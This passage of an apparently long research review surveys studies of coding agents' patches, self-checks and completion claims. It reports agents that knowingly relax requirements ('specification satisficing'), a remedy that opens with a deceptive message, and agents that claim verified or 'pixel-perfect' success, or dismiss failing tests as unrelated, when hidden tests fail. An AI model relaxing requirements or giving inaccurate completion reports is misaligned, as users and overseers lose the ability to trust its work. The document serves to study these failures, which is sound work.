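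The third task was to accept "sun" as the end of a range of weekdays. By then the file contained newer code from the project's history that used both names from the developers' version. The agent solved the task when it started from that version, but when it started from its own, 8 of the 10 tests failed because code unrelated to weekdays used those names, which were undefined.

Pan and colleagues regard the agent's first change as a repair of the symptoms, but the experiment partly caused the failure. The developer invented the name "_number_types", so a thorough repair that used a different name would have broken in the same way. In a live project, whoever wrote the newer code would have noticed that the name didn't exist.

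The parse_crontab case is also not typical, so it shows only that a narrow repair can cause trouble later. The study includes 619 later tasks in which the code inherited from an agent's earlier work passed all earlier tests but did not yet do the new task. Agents completed 57.0% of these without breaking earlier behaviour, against 54.3% when they started from the developers' code. Most of the disadvantage of building on an agent's work came from inherited code that was already failing earlier tests, as failures accumulated over successive requests.

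### Whether the agents believed their patches

Le, Yu, Shen, Pan and their colleagues graded patches, and METR's maintainers reviewed them, but none of the studies so far in this section recorded whether the agent claimed to be finished or how sure it was. Most runs probably ended with a claim of success, but the 33 patches from Opus 4.7 can't be counted as confirmed false claims of completion. They do show that the evidence available to the agent, such as the crash disappearing and the existing tests passing, was too weak to distinguish a repair from a patch that only removed the symptom.

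Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, examined the agent's judgement more directly by reading its reasoning. They found agents that had thought of a correct approach but chose one that did not meet the requirement, and decided that this was acceptable. They call this specification satisficing, after the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that seems good enough.

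Their definition turns on which premises the agent uses. Let D be the task description, r a requirement in it, and B the agent's own premises when it commits to an approach, including any conclusions it has added to the description. Specification satisficing occurs when:

- the agent considers an approach that meets r under D;
- it commits to another approach it has considered, which does not meet r under D;
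- the approach it commits to does meet r under B, so the agent accepts it.

One task involved cattrs, a Python library that turns dictionaries into typed objects. The agent had to add a mode that keeps the fields that convert and records errors for the rest. A method called refine then had to repair the failed fields with new data "while preserving structured fields", meaning those that had already converted.

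The agent, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which would have met the requirement. But if the new data left out one of those fields, that field's original error message would be lost. The agent wanted to keep the message, although the task didn't ask for this, so it decided to merge the new data with the whole original input. This meant that new data could overwrite a good field, which the agent called "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable" in its reasoning. The finished code failed 2 of 69 tests. The paper-reproduction agent made a similar choice when it passed over the required method for one that was "cleanest to implement".

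Wang and Zhang sorted the agents' reasons into four types. They counted each type in the reports agents gave when asked about such choices on 113 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs.

| Reason | What the agent concludes | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinterpretation | The requirement can mean something else | 36 | 77 |
| Narrowed scope | Some cases it covers will not arise | 22 | 95 |
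| Lowered standard | A weaker version is good enough | 19 | 32 |
| Perceived conflict | Another requirement takes priority | 13 | 23 |

GPT-5.6-Luna reported at least one such choice in 61 tasks and DeepSeek in 105. These counts don't measure how often the code was faulty. They include choices that the agent was still undecided about, and asking for examples may have encouraged agents to produce them. Two language-model annotators did the labelling, and a researcher checked only the cases where they disagreed.

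### SATISFIX: asking about choices instead of mistakes

An agent that has accepted a choice has no reason to list it as a mistake when someone asks it to review its plan. SATISFIX, Wang and Zhang's remedy, therefore begins with a different question. It works as follows:

1. Just before the agent writes code, it receives a message that claims to come from the people who wrote the task and may revise it. The message asks where the agent has concluded that a requirement could be handled differently from what the task states. For each place the agent gives the requirement, its choice and its reason.
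2. A second message admits that the task's maintainers did not send the first one and says that the task has not changed. It repeats the task description and asks the agent to list alternatives to each choice and plan how to check them against the description and the existing code. The agent must not settle anything yet.
3. A third message tells the agent to carry out the checks, decide whether to keep or change each choice, and complete the task.

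If the agent reports nothing in the first step, it simply continues with the task.

In the cattrs example, the agent reported that its choice violated "a strict reading" of the requirement, but justified it by saying that the wording was ambiguous and merging was simplest. When it reconsidered the choice, it concluded that refine must not disturb fields that had already converted. Its new code applied the new data only to failed fields and kept the original errors, so the two aims did not conflict. The code passed all 69 tests.

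Wang and Zhang tested SATISFIX on DeepSWE and on the 51 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Pro, another set of large programming jobs. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Model | DeepSWE, alone | DeepSWE, with SATISFIX | Hard SWE-bench Pro, alone | Hard SWE-bench Pro, with SATISFIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3 | 50.2 | 78.4 | 84.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 53.3 | 57.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 |
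| Qwen3.8-27B | 42.3 | 47.8 | 76.5 | 84.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | not reported | not reported | 9.8 | 21.6 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | not reported | not reported | 37.3 | 43.1 |

The average gain was 5.09 percentage points on DeepSWE and 7.06 on the 51 hard tasks, where it amounts to fewer than four more tasks solved. The DeepSWE result is more reliable because it averages four runs per model. Across all 642 tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the three models that already solved more than 90% gained between 0.2 and 1.3 points.

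Ordinary self-review helped less. Self-Refine, in which the model repeatedly criticises and revises its own work, brought GPT-5.6-Luna to 46.2% on DeepSWE at more than twice the cost of SATISFIX. Having the model check its work against a list of the requirements made no difference.

To see which parts of the method mattered, Wang and Zhang removed one part at a time and ran GPT-5.6-Luna once in each condition. The full method solved 49.6% of the tasks. When they asked the same question directly, without the advisory role, the rate fell to 43.4%, the same as with no intervention. When they kept the first step but dropped the reconsideration, the rate was 47.8%, two tasks fewer out of 113 than with the full method. That difference is well within the variation between runs, so the evidence that reconsidering the choices helps is weak. The evidence for the advisory role is stronger, though it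 also rests on single runs.

An agent could reconsider its choices and still fail the task. GPT-5.6-Luna reconsidered all 90 of the choices it had reported, yet it solved only 55.7% of the tasks involved, compared with 47.1% without SATISFIX. On the 36 tasks where DeepSeek had three or more choices to reopen, it did worse with SATISFIX, solving 44.4% compared with 54.2% without. Wang and Zhang suggest that by then the agent may have built its whole plan on those choices.

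The opening message is also a deception, even though the next one retracts it, and the researchers didn't measure whether the deception affects how the agent treats later messages. SATISFIX intervenes only once, when the agent reports that it is ready to write code, so it misses any requirement the agent relaxes afterwards. It is also designed for cases where the agent has already thought of the right approach. If the agent that patched mruby never considered the compiler, it had no such choice to report.

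## Terminal tasks: comparing an agent's checks with the official grader

Most of the code-repair studies graded a patch without recording what the agent had concluded from its own tests. Luo and colleagues studied ten agents that work in a command-line terminal, and recorded separately whether each agent's first complete solution was correct and what the agent's own check of it had shown.

The agents attempted TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks in software engineering, data science and scientific computing. An agent receives a written instruction and an isolated machine, and types commands until it judges the task complete. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) explains that hidden tests run only after that, and the agent gets credit only if every test passes. The agent therefore has to work out for itself what would count as success. It can't ask anyone, because the harness, Harbor's *Terminus-2*, gives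 it a single interactive terminal and never requests user input.

### Rebuilding and grading the first solution

The method, candidate-state replay, has three steps.

1. Three language models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3) read the record of a run without seeing its official grade. Each marks the command after which the agent first had a complete solution, and labels the agent's first check of it: the check exposed an error, passed, or gave no usable result. The majority decides.
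2. A program starts a fresh copy of the task's machine and replays the agent's commands up to the marked one.
3. The official tests grade the rebuilt state.

Luo and colleagues ran each task three times, which gave them 2,669 records. The agent reached a complete solution in 2,562 of them, and the researchers rebuilt and graded 2,498. *SWE-Residual* (2026) uses a similar replay to hand one agent's failed attempt to another. It also saves running processes and discards a rebuilt state if the tests cannot run on it.

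One task is to finish and compile a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a language for machine-checked mathematics. GLM-5.2 wrote a proof with no gaps, which Luo and colleagues mark as the first complete solution. The official tests rejected it. The agent then ran the compiler, which reported an error on line 13, where the agent had applied an assumption in the wrong direction. The agent corrected the step, recompiled the proof and stopped. The final version passed the official tests.

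The "first complete solution" here is a draft that the agent had never run. Many programmers would regard the first compilation as part of writing the proof, so the method assesses the work very early. The example may also be flawed, because the task asks for the compiled file too, which did not exist yet. If the official tests check for that file, even a perfect proof would have failed them at this point, and a successful compilation would then have counted as a missed error. The judges' instructions allow for a command that both finishes and checks a solution, which should prevent this, but the published example doesn't use that option. Luo and colleagues don't say how often the problem arises.

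The judges agreed less about where the first solution was than about what the check showed. All three chose exactly the same location in 74.29% of the runs and the same labels in 85.16%. On 20 runs that people had reviewed and corrected, the individual judges were right 77% to 87% of the time. That comparison covered only whether a solution existed, whether the agent checked it and what the check showed. Nobody reports comparing the judges' locations with human review, although the grade depends on the location.

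The official tests can be wrong too. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks to produce version 2.1. In 57% of those, the instruction and the tests didn't match. The tests for one task, for example, required the agent to leave a database file unchanged byte for byte, which the original instruction didn't mention. On five tasks, repairs that centred on the tests raised success from at most 15% to more than 50%, because the old tests had been rejecting valid solutions. If an agent correctly judged such a solution to be valid on the unrepaired version, Luo and colleagues would have counted its check as a missed error.

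Some tests probably remain too lenient. *Veritas* (2026) tested a later edition, Terminal-Bench 4.0, on 133 candidate results derived from the reference solutions. The official tests accepted 44, but 10 of those violated a requirement the tests didn't check.

### What the checks caught

Apart from the few checks with no usable result, each first solution falls into one of four groups.

| First solution | The agent's check exposes an error | The agent's check passes |
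|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Detected error | Missed error |
| Correct | False alarm | Correct pass |

Luo and colleagues calculate four rates from this table, here with the average and range across the ten agents:

- Error detection rate, Pr(error | incorrect): 61.43%, from 48.9% to 71.5%.
- Error-signal precision, Pr(incorrect | error): 92.65%, from 85.5% to 98.7%.
- Correct pass rate, Pr(pass | correct): 90.25%, from 86.8% to 93.1%.
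- Verification pass reliability, Pr(correct | pass): 51.52%, from 29.8% to 67.3%.

Agents attempted a check after 99.53% of their complete solutions, so skipping the check is rarely the problem. The Terminus-2 harness may encourage checking a little. Its basic prompt has no instruction to verify anything, but according to *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), the agent must declare the task complete in two consecutive turns before the run ends. The judges did not count the second declaration as a check, though they would have counted any test the agent ran because of it. Agents also check frequently outside this harness. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents ran tests before 99.7% of the 600 code submissions that the researchers sampled.

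The judges had to count as a pass any completed check that matched the agent's expectation, even a file listing that showed only that the output existed. The 51.52% therefore includes both proper tests and superficial checks, and a demanding test may deserve more trust. The judges also counted an error as detected if the terminal output visibly contradicted the task, even when the agent overlooked it, so agents may have noticed fewer than 61.43% of the errors at that point.

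### Why a pass means so little

Correct solutions usually pass the agent's check, but barely half of the solutions that pass are correct. Like claim precision, that fraction depends on what share of all solutions are correct.

Let p be the share of first solutions that are correct, c the correct pass rate and d the error detection rate. Correct solutions that pass make up c × p of the total, and incorrect ones that pass make up (1 − d) × (1 − p). So:

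pass reliability = c × p / [c × p + (1 − d) × (1 − p)]

Suppose 30 of 100 first solutions are correct. About 27 of them pass the agent's checks, given a correct pass rate of 90.25%. About 27 of the 70 incorrect solutions also pass, given a detection rate of 61.43%, so about 50% of the solutions that pass are correct. If 80 of the 100 are correct instead, about 72 correct solutions and 8 incorrect ones pass, so about 90% of the solutions that pass are correct.

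These two results are calculated from the study's averages, not measured, and they count the few unresolved checks of incorrect solutions as passes. For the study's actual rate of correct first solutions, 31.93%, the formula gives a pass reliability of 52%, close to the measured 51.52%.

A pass multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by c / (1 − d), or about 2.3, while an error result multiplies the odds that it is incorrect by about 6. The 92.65% figure for error results was this high partly because so many of the first solutions were incorrect. With a better agent, a pass would be more reliable and an error result less reliable. If 80 of 100 first solutions were correct, for example, the checks would flag about 12 of the incorrect solutions and 8 of the correct ones, so only about 61% of error results would be right.

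The agents already differ in this way. The table shows six of the ten, with all figures in percent.

| Agent | First solution correct | Errors detected | Passes that were right | Detected errors repaired | Final solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 69.8 | 29.8 | 23.7 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 19.9 | 71.5 | 43.9 | 25.4 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6 | 48.9 | 55.8 | 67.9 | 77.2 |
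| Opus-4.8 | 49.2 | 57.8 | 67.3 | 71.2 | 77.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8 | 53.8 | 62.8 | 75.7 | 78.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2 | 49.6 | 64.2 | 75.5 | 78.7 |

Of the ten agents, the four with the highest final scores have the four lowest detection rates. When GPT-5.5 passed its own work, it was right more than twice as often as Qwen3.5-9B, but only because it started with far more correct solutions. If Qwen3.5-9B had started with as many and kept its own detection rate, its passes would have been right about 75% of the time. That doesn't make Qwen3.5-9B the better judge of its work, because a weak agent probably makes more mistakes that a compiler rejects at once, and a strong agent's remaining mistakes are harder to see.

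### What checking does achieve

Average accuracy rose from 31.93% for the agents' first complete solutions, before any testing, to 57.34% for their last, a gain of 25.4 percentage points. The gain ranged from 14.6 points for Qwen3.5-9B to 36.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. By a rough calculation from the per-agent figures, fixing errors that the first check exposed accounts for 18 or 19 of the 25 points. Later checks and revisions presumably account for the rest.

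Checking clearly improves an agent's work, because the agent catches and repairs some of its errors. A pass is still poor evidence that the work is correct, because the agent misses other errors.

Agents repaired 49.36% of the errors their checks exposed. Across the ten agents, the repair rate has a correlation of 0.98 with final accuracy, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign of how important recovery is. Some of that correlation follows from the definition of a successful repair, which requires a correct final solution. More capable models will also tend to do well on both measures.

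An agent may also leave an error unrepaired because it ran out of time. In the harnesses Buchanan and colleagues tested, more than half of the failed attempts on TerminalBench 2.1 ended at the time limit. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower in Terminus-2 than in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, but most of the gap disappeared when both had up to 32 times as much time. The *LemonHarness Technical Report* (2026) reports its developers' own figure of 91.76% for GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark, compared with 78.65% in Luo and colleagues' runs. All ten agents ran in Terminus-2, so their detection and repair rates could be quite different in other harnesses.

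### The last test before stopping

A user is more likely to rely on an agent's last check than on its first. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at agents' last tests in a different setting, with nine agents in Claude Code and one in Codex. The agents extended features of real software in stages, and hidden tests graded the new behaviour at each one.

Of the stages that ended with the agent's own test passing, 52.7% passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. The passing test therefore multiplied the odds of success by only about 1.1. One likely reason is that by the time of its last test, the agent has fixed the errors its tests can reveal, so most of the remaining errors are ones those tests cannot find. These agents were also building on their own earlier code, which often contained mistakes.

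More thorough checks helped, but not by much. When the agent's checks covered every acceptance criterion in the specification, 54.9% of stages passed, compared with 42.1% when they covered only some. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages where the checks covered every criterion and the agent's test passed, but the hidden tests failed. In 34 of them, the agent had already received a specification stating the first expectation it failed to meet, but it had tested the right requirement for the wrong result.

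In 321 of the 367 stages where the last test failed, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its changes or predated them, but it had run the same test on the starting code to confirm this in only 23. Dismissing a failure was often harmless, since 45.2% of the stages that ended on a failed test still passed the hidden tests. The clean completion reports that Zeng and colleagues counted were only slightly more informative, as the odds of success were about 1.4 times as high with such a report.

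### Near misses

The official grade in Luo and colleagues' study is either pass or fail, so a proof that doesn't compile and a program that meets all but one condition both count as incorrect. The study doesn't count weaker substitutes separately, so it doesn't show how often agents detected them. The rate is probably below the 61.43% for all errors, because gross failures tend to be obvious when the agent runs the program.

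Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, read all 45 failed runs of Kimi K3 on a 63-task selection from Terminal-Bench 4 in a harness called openJiuwen. The agent wrote a final report in 35 of them and claimed in each report that it had verified every requirement. In three cases, the agent had seen a discrepancy but blamed something outside its work, and each time the official tests failed on exactly that point.

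One task is to design the circuitry of an 8-bit game console whose video output must match a reference frame pixel by pixel. The agent doesn't get the reference frame, so it wrote a software model of the console for comparison. Genuine repairs cut the number of mismatched pixels by a factor of more than 100. To remove the last few mismatches, the agent compared frame 60 from its model with frame 40 from the circuit. The mismatch fell to zero, and the agent reported that the output was pixel-perfect. After a prompt from the harness, it spent seven more turns rechecking with the same comparison. The official grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong.

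Only 0.2% of the picture was wrong, so this was a very close substitute for the requested console, but it failed the one condition the task stressed. The same model in another harness, DeepSeek Harness, found and removed the remaining defect and passed every test. With one run in each harness, the difference could be luck, but the success shows that the model could fix the defect.

### Training on a stronger model's checks

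Luo and colleagues also trained three smaller models to check and repair their own work better. They used distillation, in which a weaker model, the student, learns to imitate records of a stronger one, the teacher. Usually the teacher performs the whole task, so the student learns to check the teacher's solutions. In use, though, the student must check its own solutions, which contain more mistakes and different kinds of mistakes.

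Their alternative, student-conditioned verification distillation, starts from the student's mistakes:

1. The student works on a training task until it has a complete solution, right or wrong.
2. The teacher, GLM-5.2, takes over with the same history and the same terminal. A temporary instruction tells it to check the solution against the request, repair any defect and check again.
3. The researchers keep the run only if the final result passes the task's tests, and they delete the temporary instruction.
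4. The student trains on the teacher's part of the run. Its own part remains as context, but it doesn't learn to repeat it.

In symbols, if a_t is the teacher's action at step t and h_t is the task and everything that happened before that step, training minimises

L = −Σ log π(a_t | h_t)

where π is the probability that the student gives to the action, and the sum runs only over the steps after the handover. The loss is small when the student would probably have done what the teacher did.

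Under the temporary instruction, a check counts as evidence only if it runs after the last relevant edit, examines the real result, and gets its expected answer from somewhere other than the code it is testing.

The table shows the percentage of TerminalBench 2.1 tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| Student | Before training | Trained on the teacher's full runs | Trained on the teacher's continuations |
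|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.59 | 27.72 | 36.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.44 | 55.06 | 63.30 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.20 | 45.32 | 49.81 |

The new method added between 9.74 and 16.85 points. For each student, both kinds of training used the same 7,500 or so tasks, so extra data doesn't explain the difference between the last two columns. The two methods differed even more on SWE-bench Verified, which the models hadn't been trained for. Learning from the teacher's full runs lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score there by almost 26 points, while the new method lowered it by 2.2 and slightly raised the other two models' scores.

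It is less certain that the solutions must be the student's own. In a separate comparison, Qwen3.5-9B reached 33.33% after training on continuations of its own solutions and 29.21% after training on continuations of the teacher's. Continuations of the other two students' solutions gave results in between. This order fits Luo and colleagues' explanation, but each figure averages only three runs, and results within a condition varied by several points.

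Luo and colleagues give no detection rate for the trained models, so it isn't known whether they got better at finding their errors. The average gain across the three student models was 12.73 points, of which 5.50 came from better first solutions, before any check, and 7.24 came afterwards. The net improvement after the first solution rose from about 24% to about 35% of the number of solutions that were wrong at first.

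Either better detection or better repair could explain that rise. Before training, the three students' checks already exposed 66% to 72% of errors, but the students repaired only 24% to 33% of those errors. Repair therefore had more room to improve. The selection of training runs also favoured repair, because the researchers kept every run that ended correctly, however weak its checks were.

Higher pass reliability would not settle the question either. Even if the students' detection and correct pass rates had not changed, their better first solutions alone would have raised it from about 38% to about 46%.

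## Chains of code changes: mistakes the agent never notices

Each terminal task starts on a fresh machine, so an error the agent misses doesn't affect later tasks. In ongoing software work, each request starts from the code the last one left behind. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, by Alejandro Cuadron and Arpit Gupta of Amazon, measures what happens when nobody checks that code between requests.

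Cuadron and Gupta cut the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. Each request corresponds to one or more successive commits in which the developers changed both the program and its tests. A language model turned the new tests into a written specification. The agent gets the specification but never sees the tests.

Every request opens a new conversation with no memory of the earlier ones, and nobody tells the agent that it is working on a chain. The agent edits the code, runs whatever checks it likes and calls a submit tool when it believes it has met the specification, so each submission is a completion claim. A grader then runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones. New behaviour that fails its tests is a silent miss, and a test that passed before the request but now fails is a regression. Nobody tells the agent about either kind of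 failure, and the next request begins.

A chain is complete if the final code passes every hidden test. Ten models attempted each chain eight times and completed 51% on average. The table shows results for five of the models, in percent.

| Model | Chains complete at the end | Chains with no failure at any request | Chains with a regression | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7 | 55.8 | 22.9 | 84.0 |
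| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6 | 50.5 | 28.1 | 80.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2 | 38.7 | 35.1 | 75.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1 | 40.9 | 30.1 | 73.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2 | 27.5 | 42.4 | 66.2 |
| Average of all ten | 51.4 | 39.6 | 35.2 | 74.1 |

Agents sometimes repair an earlier mistake while working on a later request, so some chains that had failures along the way are complete at the end. But only 27% of the tests that failed at some point passed again, usually within one or two requests.

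### Two success rates for single requests

The paper's summary reports that agents complete 95% of requests taken one at a time, and elsewhere the paper reports 66% to 84% for the requests in these chains. The two figures refer to different starting code.

In the runs behind the 95% figure, the agent starts from the developers' own code, which passes all its tests. The requests are also probably easier than average, because Cuadron and Gupta used only points in a chain that the same model had reached with its own code passing every test. Depending on the model, 40 to 64 of the 140 projects had no such point.

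The 66% to 84% covers all the requests in the unattended runs, where the agent starts from its own earlier code, whether or not that code works. The grader also counts a request as incomplete if a test from an earlier request is still failing. A mistake at request 3 that the agent never repairs can therefore make every later request count as incomplete too. In 18.3% of all requests, the agent made no new mistake and the request was incomplete only because of an old one.

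New failures occurred in 8.6% of requests. If only these count as errors, the agents' claim precision was about 91%, much higher than in the paper-reproduction study or in Zeng and colleagues' chains.

### How small failure rates compound

Even a low failure rate spoils many chains. If f is the chance that a request introduces the first failure into a chain, the share of chains still clean after 20 requests is

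(1 − f)^20

With a 3% chance of a mistake per change, 54% of 20-change chains stay clean (0.97^20), and with a 6% chance, 29% do (0.94^20). The ten models fall roughly within this range. Based on each model's measured rate, the predicted shares of clean chains are 56.8% for Opus 5.5 and 28.7% for Opus 4.8. The actual shares on the first attempt were 55.7% and 27.5%.

The rate of first failures rose over the chain, from 3.3% in the first five requests to 6.7% in the last five for GPT-6 Astra, and from 1.9% to 3.5% for Opus 5.5. Earlier mistakes caught by the tests cannot explain the rise, because each first failure occurred in code that had passed its tests until then. Later requests may be harder, or there may be more existing behaviour to break.

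Compounding also changes how to read the fall from 95% to 51%. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue that a long task reveals a weakness specific to long tasks only if agents do worse than matched short tasks would predict. Even then, the gap doesn't identify the cause. If every request had the unrounded success rate from the developers' code, 94.5%, an agent would get all 20 right about 32% of the time. The agents got all 20 right in almost 40% of chains. This baseline is rough, because the selected requests differ from the rest and chains vary in difficulty. But the fall is no evidence that one mistake causes the next, since 20 chances to fail are enough to produce it.

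The same caution applies to *EvoClaw*, an earlier OpenHands benchmark of continuous development. Leading agents often score above 80% on isolated tasks, but the best overall score in *EvoClaw*'s continuous setting was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6.

### Who wrote the code, and whether anyone checked it

As a chain of code changes goes on, more of the code is the agent's own, and more of it contains errors. Cuadron and Gupta had to separate these two trends to find out whether mistakes cause further mistakes.

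They first held correctness fixed. An agent built the first few requests, retrying each one until it passed its hidden tests or reached a cap on retries. It then attempted the next request eight times starting from that code and eight times starting from the developers' code at the same point. Across eleven models, the success rate from the agent's own code ranged from 3.6 percentage points lower than from the developers' code to 0.8 points higher, and averaged 1 point lower. The difference was statistically clear for only three models. Pan and colleagues likewise found no disadvantage in inherited agent code that passed all earlier tests. The comparison doesn't cover code for requests that the agent could never get right.

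In the second experiment, five models continued from code in which they had just missed a request, with the mistakes left in. Cuadron and Gupta counted only failures of the next request's own tests. The failure rate averaged 18 points higher than after a correct request. Part of this increase arises because hard requests tend to follow other hard requests, so the researchers also had three models attempt the same next requests starting from the developers' code.

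| Model | Next request fails after an unrepaired miss | Same request fails on the developers' code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.8% | 13.1% | 8.7 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 13.5% | 15.0 points |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 5.6% | 19.4 points |

About half of the original increase disappears for Fable 5, and more than a third for Astra. The remaining difference for Fable 5 is also compatible with no effect, since its 95% interval runs from −2.2 to 20.4 points. The evidence is stronger for the other two, and overall it supports the claim that an unnoticed mistake makes the next request more likely to fail.

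The mechanism is less clear. If later code fails because it relies on the faulty part, the effect should be weaker when the next request doesn't touch that part. But in those cases the differences were 25.8, 21.4 and 14.0 points, with very wide intervals. Some of the effect could come from the set-up, because the agents continued the same conversation after a miss but started a new one on the developers' code. Fable 5 and Kimi K3 also ran with different reasoning settings in the two conditions.

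### A passing test that hardly matters

The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Of the submissions that passed their last tests, 8.3% still failed the hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. Passing the last tests multiplied the odds of success by only about 1.04. The first check of a terminal task was much more useful, exposing about 61% of errors, but Wang and colleagues' multiplier for the last test before stopping was also low, at about 1.1.

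One reason is that agents often test the wrong part of the program. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) examined every unsuccessful run in another set of software tasks. In 75.3% of them, the agent hadn't tested the path a user would take, or had tested a helper function or stand-in instead. For example, a new internal routine for merging data can pass the agent's test while the live service still uses the old one. The percentage covers only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents that tested this way succeeded.

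Other failures involve behaviour the agent doesn't know it must preserve. In cleo, a library for command-line programs, request 8 was for three decorators, short labels that a programmer puts above a function. The two for arguments and options had to register the function as a command even when used alone. GPT-5.6 implemented this correctly. Request 9 was for decorators that could be stacked on one function, with a separate command decorator completing the registration. The request included nothing about using a decorator alone.

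In its new conversation, GPT-5.6 looked for older behaviour that it should preserve. It saw that the decorators had appeared only in the latest commit and concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve". That commit was its own work on request 8. It rewrote the decorators so that those for arguments and options only stored information, tested the stacked form, and submitted after 41 application tests passed. The new test passed, but two tests from request 8 failed and kept failing for the rest of the chain.

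In 38.5% of first failures, as here, the agent's change passed the new request's tests but broke earlier behaviour. A grader that ran only the new tests would have accepted all of these. Of the 731 first failures that included a regression, 624 undid the agent's own work by breaking a test from an earlier request in the same chain.

Agents do occasionally have a warning of the mistake they miss. Cuadron and Gupta sampled 300 misses from an earlier set of runs that kept each chain in a single conversation. In at least 43, the agent's own output named a test that later failed in grading, and the agent's last mention of that test still reported it as failing.

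### Asking another model to review the code

A second agent might find mistakes that an agent can't find in its own work. Cuadron and Gupta collected 109 faulty implementations from each of the ten models and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model, giving 1,090 pairs. All ten models reviewed all 2,180 implementations, for a total of 21,800 reviews.

The reviewer saw a finished implementation in a fresh container. The researchers had rewritten the version history to remove anything that identified the author. The reviewer could write and run its own tests, with up to 60 model calls and 45 minutes of tool use. It then had to accept, reject or abstain. It reviewed each implementation separately and didn't know that a matching one existed.

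Reviewers were right 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They erred in different directions, as these four show.

| Reviewer | Faulty code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs in which both verdicts were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

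The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted most of the code they reviewed, including 77% to 95% of the faulty code. The three GPT models rejected much more of the faulty code, but they also rejected 42% to 58% of the correct code. They were considerably more lenient with their own code. The reviewers' tests didn't help much either. Opus 5.5 did best, but its tests failed the faulty version and passed the correct one in only 12.8% of the pairs.

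Even Opus 5.5 would raise mostly false alarms in ordinary use, because most submissions are correct. Suppose it reviewed 1,000 submissions and 86 were faulty, as in the unattended runs. At its measured rates, it would reject about 20 of the 86 faulty submissions and about 71 of the 914 correct ones, so only 22% of its rejections would be justified.

The test was hard because every faulty implementation had already got past the agent that wrote it, so the obvious errors were gone. Some were faulty only because they broke an earlier request, which a reviewer who knows only the current request has little chance of spotting. The reviewer of the cleo code, for instance, would need to know that a decorator used alone should still register a command. The 53% is therefore a poor guide to how well a model would review code if it had the project's full requirements, but it is evidence against using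 a second model with only this information as the sole check between requests.

### One message from outside

The hidden tests can alert agents to mistakes they haven't noticed. In another run, if any of the chain's tests failed after any of requests 1 to 19, the agent got one chance to repair its work before the next request. It received the specification again in a new conversation, with a message that said external verification had failed and told it to fix the code, but didn't say what was wrong.

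Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. GLM-5.3 gained 22.1 points, while GPT-5.6 gained only 1.1. Opus 5.5 rose from 66.8% on its first attempt to 73.9%. Astra rose from 51.1% to 53.9%, which could be due to chance. With one attempt per chain in each condition, seven of the ten gains were statistically clear.

The repairs also raised the share of chains with a regression by 3.2 to 8.9 percentage points, although only four of the increases were statistically clear. One likely reason is that the agent has to fix code it no longer remembers writing.

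Naming the failing tests helped much more than the bare message. Complete results are available for two models.

| Model | Failures repaired after one bare message | After up to four bare messages | After one message naming the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 28.8% | 44.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 12.6% | 14.4% | 37.1% |

The names probably help because the agent can tell from them which behaviour to examine. Without them, an agent that has misread the specification may misread it the same way again. The more specific message also led Opus 5.5 to break a working test in more of its repair rounds, 12.0% compared with 7.2% after the bare message.

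Remembering the original work also seems to help. In the earlier runs with one continuous conversation, five models repaired 29% to 45% of their misses after the bare message alone. The next request failed 3.4% to 12.4% of the time after a successful repair, compared with 22.7% to 31.1% after a failed one. If the mistakes that agents fixed were the easier ones, as seems likely, this comparison exaggerates the benefit of repair.

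A user who tries the program can provide the same signal without writing tests, but will sometimes be wrong. Cuadron and Gupta simulated this by randomly telling agents that correct work had failed. In a continuous conversation, the work still passed after about 98% of the unnecessary repair rounds. When each repair started in a new conversation and one in ten correct submissions was wrongly reported as failing, between 3.5% and 11.4% of these repairs broke a working test. When half of correct submissions were wrongly reported as failing, Opus 5.5 completed 67% of a 100-chain sample, compared with 76% when no reports were false and 69% with no feedback.

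### Could the specifications be at fault?

A language model wrote every specification from the hidden tests, and it may have left out something that the tests require.

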